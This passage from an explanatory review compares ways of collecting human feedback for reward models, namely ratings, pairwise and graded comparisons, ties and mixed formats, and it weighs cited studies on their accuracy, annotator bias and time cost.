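|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| The same, plus a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| The same, plus slightly better or worse | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. On new pairs from the training dataset, the labels made at most about half a point of difference. In a separate test with a fixed number of labels, making a quarter of them ties raised Gemma's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% but left Llama's almost unchanged. Larger shares of ties gave mixed results, and training on nothing but ties failed completely.

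These grades measure how many people would agree, so a spelling correction that everyone prefers still gets the top grade. Liu and colleagues also prove that, if annotators' labels are right on average, finer labels and plain comparisons have the same expected loss. Finer labels help because they contain less noise, so a developer needs fewer of them, but they don't resolve Whitfill and Slocum's objection.

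A tie can also mean that the choice was difficult. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference from conflict. Someone deciding whether to save an old sandwich or a plastic bag from a runaway trolley may be indifferent, while someone deciding between their mother and 1,000 strangers may be conflicted. A tie button records both as a gap of zero. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when the answer didn't distinguish indifference from conflict.

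Human grades contain some information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on NVIDIA's graded comparisons. The models learned how large a gap in scores separates "slightly better" from "better", rather than using values fixed in advance. The best model predicted the exact grade for 30% of 448 new pairs and came within one grade for 73%. It made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for a model trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The advantage over simpler ways of using grades was less consistent, as their most successful method had the highest average score in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset, starting model and test.

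Kaufmann and colleagues found a smaller gain from asking annotators how strong their preferences were. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair and called their preference slight or clear. Training on these labels raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Using the level of agreement among the four people raised it by 3 points. Halpern and colleagues mention response time as another possible clue, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, but using it with MultiPref lowered the score by about 5 points.

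Agreement is a kind of win rate, so its success supports the Bradley–Terry idea that win rates help predict which response people prefer. That success doesn't show that agreement measures importance, because the benchmark doesn't give important cases more weight.

Comparisons could show how much an improvement matters if people compared improvements as well as responses. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, a person's ranking of the differences between options is enough to determine the options' utilities for that person, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Without giving a numerical score, an annotator could say whether correcting the medical error matters more than improving the wording. The two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof would answer differently.

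## Which format gives more reliable data for the same effort?

Ratings are hard to combine because people use scales differently. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) describes a lenient reviewer who never scores below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a strict one who never scores above 0.4. If each reviews a different paper, the lenient reviewer's paper scores higher even if it is worse. People also spread their scores differently, so one person's 0.2 and 0.3 may mean the same as another's 0.1 and 0.9.

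Ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale as well. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to rate language model responses from 1 to 7. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, and many were 7s, which leaves little room to separate good responses from excellent ones. A rater's standards may also drift during the work. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) mention this drift as a reason to prefer comparisons, but they did not measure it.

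The usual correction subtracts each person's average rating, and sometimes also divides by how widely that person's ratings vary. This can do harm when each person gives few ratings. An annotator who happens to receive ten good responses will look lenient, and the correction will lower all ten scores. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, program chair of the ICML conference in 2012, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". The correction may work better for annotators who rate hundreds of responses.

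An annotator's leniency cancels out in a comparison because it applies to both responses, but the order of the responses may affect the choice. Wang and colleagues found that annotators in the HelpSteer2-Preference data preferred the second response in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. Ratings of the same responses favored the second by a similar margin, so the second responses may simply have been better.

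### When comparing beats scoring

Anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison, so ratings might be at least as informative as comparisons. Shah and colleagues tested this in seven experiments, each with 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, a randomly chosen group answered with numbers, and the rest saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the higher value. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

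| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photos | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
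| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Judging the relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in every task. The difference was largest for distances, probably because people who don't know how many miles separate two cities can often still tell which of two pairs is farther apart. It was smallest for taglines, the task most like judging AI responses. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so the error rates for those two tasks measure how often workers disagreed.

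The times are for a whole task, and workers who made comparisons gave fewer answers than those who gave ratings. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reuses data from six of the experiments, and its response counts imply that the workers making comparisons saw each item only once, so ten taglines took ten ratings but only five comparisons. Each tagline comparison therefore took about 50 seconds, and each rating about 34. For distances, comparisons were still faster per answer, at about 11 seconds against 19 for a rating.

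Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee better estimates, because a comparison has only two possible outcomes and a rating can have many. Shah and colleagues therefore compared the two formats mathematically. In their model, a rating is an item's true quality plus random noise, and a comparison depends on the difference between two qualities plus noise of a different size. If people give n ratings spread evenly over d items, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the average squared error of the best estimates is:

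error = dσ² / n

The error from comparisons also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, with its own σ and an extra factor that depends on how far apart the items are. Once there is enough data, which format is better depends on the noise levels, and collecting more data doesn't change it. However, the theorem gives only an upper and a lower limit for the extra factor, and the upper limit is at least 400,000 times the lower one, so a developer can't use it to work out how much less noisy comparisons have to be. The researchers suggest running a small pilot on questions with known answers, but such questions are hard to find for matters of taste, such as which of two poems is better.

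They also estimated the true values in three tasks from the answers of five workers per format. Comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat smaller error for piano notes. Scores had a slightly smaller error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358). But workers who counted the mistakes took more than three times as long as those who compared, so a developer could have collected many more comparisons in the same working time.

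### What ratings on unknown scales still reveal

Ratings can be inefficient even when raters never make mistakes, if nobody knows how strict each rater is. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies raters who agree on the order of the items and give a thumbs-up to everything above a personal threshold. Suppose two responses have qualities of 0.70 and 0.72, and raters' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only one rater in 50 will rate the two responses differently, whereas any rater could identify the better one with a single comparison.

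Villemaud and colleagues prove that ranking n items almost perfectly from ratings requires a number of raters proportional to n², while sorting them by comparisons takes on the order of n log n answers. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that means 10,000 raters or about 660 comparisons. Differences in raters' strictness are useful in this model because if everyone had the same threshold, ratings could only divide the items into two groups.

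The model assumes that people always get comparisons right, which makes comparisons look more reliable than they are. In practice, a choice between items with qualities of 0.70 and 0.72 would be close to a coin flip. A rougher ranking, with each item within a few places of its true position, needs only about as many raters as items. Developers of reward models also rarely need a complete ranking of 100 responses to one prompt.

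Wang and Shah reach a more favorable conclusion about ratings. Many people believe that if raters' scales are unknown, only the order of each person's ratings is worth using. Suppose two reviewers each rate one of two papers, assigned at random. A single rating gives no order, so on this view there is no better way to pick the stronger paper than a coin flip. Choosing the paper with the higher score is also no better than a coin flip if one reviewer always scores higher than the other.

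But the size of the gap contains information. Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scored paper with a probability that rises with the gap g, for example:

P(pick the higher score) = ½ × (1 + g / (1 + g))

Suppose the papers' true qualities are 0.8 and 0.3, and the second reviewer adds 1 to every score.

- If the second reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3. The gap is 1.5, and the rule picks the better paper 80% of the time.
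- If the second reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 1.3 and 0.8. The gap is only 0.5, and the rule picks the better paper 33% of the time.

On average, the rule is right 57% of the time. Wang and Shah prove that it always beats a coin flip, whatever the reviewers' scales, as long as each reviewer would give a better paper a higher score. The advantage is small, though. In a simulation with one biased reviewer, the rule was wrong about 45% of the time. When both reviewers reported the true qualities, it was still wrong about 38% of the time, while choosing the higher score would always have been right.

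Wang and Shah extend the result to reviewers who each rate two items, and show that a method using the ratings can beat any method that uses only their order. This assumes that people's ratings put items in the same order as their comparisons would, so they exclude quick crowd work, where that may not be true. People who judge AI responses could resemble either careful reviewers or hurried crowd workers.

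### Do ratings and comparisons of AI responses agree?

Bansal and colleagues tested both formats on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. Thirteen crowd workers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. Four workers judged each item in each format. The researchers then checked whether the ratings and the comparisons favored the same response.

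The two formats agreed on only 40.6% of the pairs, not much more than the 33% expected from unrelated answers with the same proportions of wins and ties. In most of the mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). The formats produced opposite winners for 14% of all pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both had a winner.

Part of the mismatch comes from differences between people, because different workers did the two tasks. One person's comparison agreed with the majority view of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Ratings and comparisons agreed 63% of the time under the same scoring. The two measurements aren't strictly equivalent, but they suggest that changing the format may matter little more than changing the person. A single judge can also be inconsistent. GPT-3.5 judged about 42,000 pairs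 in both formats, and its ratings matched its comparisons only 42% of the time.

The researchers suggest that people judge responses by different criteria in each format, but they offer little evidence for this. The paper's abstract says that raters favored dense responses and that people making comparisons favored accuracy. However, in the example the paper discusses, the people making comparisons preferred the denser response and the raters marked it down.

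They also tested the effect on training. They trained one reward model on 24,600 ratings and another on 46,500 comparisons, all from GPT-3.5, not from people. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. The table shows how many percentage points this added to Alpaca's win rate against an OpenAI model.

| How people judged the results | Reward model trained on comparisons | Reward model trained on ratings |
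|---|---|---|
| By comparing | +11.2 | +5.3 |
| By rating | +4.3 | +5.0 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favors models trained on feedback in that format. The first row supports this, but the difference in the second row is tiny. The comparison model also had almost twice as many labels, which cost four times as much to collect, so the study did not compare the formats at equal effort.

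Wang and colleagues' test is better matched because the same annotators rated and then compared the same responses. This may be why the ratings and comparisons agreed much more closely than in Bansal's study, though people who have just rated two responses may also try to be consistent when comparing them. The researchers trained reward models from the same starting model, Llama 3.1 70B, and tested them on RewardBench.

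| Human feedback used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain comparisons | 91.5 |
| Graded comparisons | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then plain comparisons | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then graded comparisons | 93.7 |

A further adjustment to the last model raised its score to 94.1. Ratings and graded comparisons did about equally well, even though RewardBench only tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses. Plain comparisons did slightly worse, and adding them to ratings didn't improve the results. The differences are small for a test with 2,985 items, but they fit the researchers' conclusion that the format matters less than whether training uses everything the annotators recorded.

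The comparisons needed a lot of cleaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators' raw graded comparisons scored only 0.49. Agreement rose to 0.84 when the researchers discarded outlying answers and dropped pairs whose remaining answers still differed widely, and to 0.88 when they also dropped pairs with no overall preference. Agreement on helpfulness ratings in the original dataset was 0.79. Some of the reliability of the final comparisons therefore comes from removing the difficult cases.

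### How long does each answer take?

The relative speed of the two formats depends on how much of the work is reading. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a very small study, people took an average of 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one. Five ratings for each of 1,000 paintings would take an estimated 38 hours, and five comparisons per painting would take 15. But it took ten comparisons per painting, or 30 hours, to perform about as well as the ratings, which reduces the time saved from about 60% to 21%.

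*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time between rating image captions and comparing them. Its eight participants took about 10 seconds per rating, much of it spent reading. They said comparisons felt more natural.

Reading takes up even more of the time when responses are long. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they took 455 seconds, 9% longer. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators likewise needed only slightly more time to name a price. If reading takes nearly all of the time, a comparison takes about as long as two ratings, because the annotator has to read two responses. Rating both responses and then comparing them would take little longer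 than doing either alone.

Rankings can yield more comparisons from the same amount of reading. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), the time people took to rank words by sentiment grew roughly linearly with the number of words. If the same is true of responses, ranking nine, as InstructGPT's annotators sometimes did, would take at most 2.25 times as long as ranking four but yield six times as many pairs, though the pairs would contain overlapping information. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), experts comparing whole groups of robot videos gave 86.7% more preferences than with pairs. Comparing groups would be harder with text, which people can't take in at a glance.

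The number of comparisons needed also depends on how pairs are chosen. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) uses a simulation with 100 items to compare random pairing with a method that keeps choosing pairs whose outcome is uncertain. Random pairing with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 comparisons to do better than the second method did with fewer than 2,500. The reduction would probably be smaller in RLHF, where annotators compare a handful of responses to the same prompt and there are few pairs to choose from.

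### Collecting both

A developer who collects both formats needs a way to put them on one scale. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, propose a model called SCoRa, which treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary response on the line between good and bad. If a response has the hidden score r and the imaginary one has the score t, then, apart from the choice of units:

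P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − t)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with t as the opponent's score. The model estimates t along with the scores of the real responses. A version for finer ratings works similarly. The model uses the same threshold for all raters, so it doesn't correct for strict and lenient raters.

Fageot and colleagues tested SCoRa on synthetic data with 100 items. When a comparison took the same effort as a rating, using only ratings, only comparisons or half of each gave nearly the same accuracy, with comparisons slightly ahead. To find conditions that favor a mix, they then assumed that a comparison takes eight times as much effort as a rating, gave the best items much more weight in the measure of accuracy, and used the ratings to decide which items to compare. At the highest total effort they tested, the weighted correlation between estimated and true scores was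 about 0.6 for either format alone and over 0.9 for a mix. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the effort worked about equally well.

That budget would cover 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than a developer is likely to collect. The simulated items also belonged to five groups, which the model was given in advance. The measured times are far from showing that a comparison takes eight times as much effort as a rating, except perhaps where a rating takes almost no effort, as when chatbot users click thumbs-up on an answer they have already read.

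In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) simulate finding the best few items in a pool, such as the best of many language models, on a more realistic budget equal to four ratings per item. They assume that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is right 75% of the time and a comparison 85%. Their method chooses each question based on the answers so far. It spends most of the first half of the budget on ratings to find the promising items, then increasingly compares items close to the cutoff.

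With ratings alone, the chosen items fell short of the true best ones by 1.3 to 16 times as much as with a mix of ratings and comparisons. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mix when a comparison took twice as much effort as a rating, which is roughly the ratio one would expect for long responses. When a comparison took three times as much effort as a rating, the shortfall grew by 57–167% with comparisons alone and by 43–88% with the mix.

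Differences in strictness between evaluators had little effect in these simulations. When Goldberger and Rudi made half the evaluators stricter than the method assumed and the other half more lenient, the shortfall changed by less than 7% in the three cases they tested. Each answer came from a different, randomly chosen evaluator, so strictness acted like extra noise and didn't consistently favor any item. Developers get some of the same protection if they assign annotators to responses at random, but not if one strict person rates all the responses from one model.
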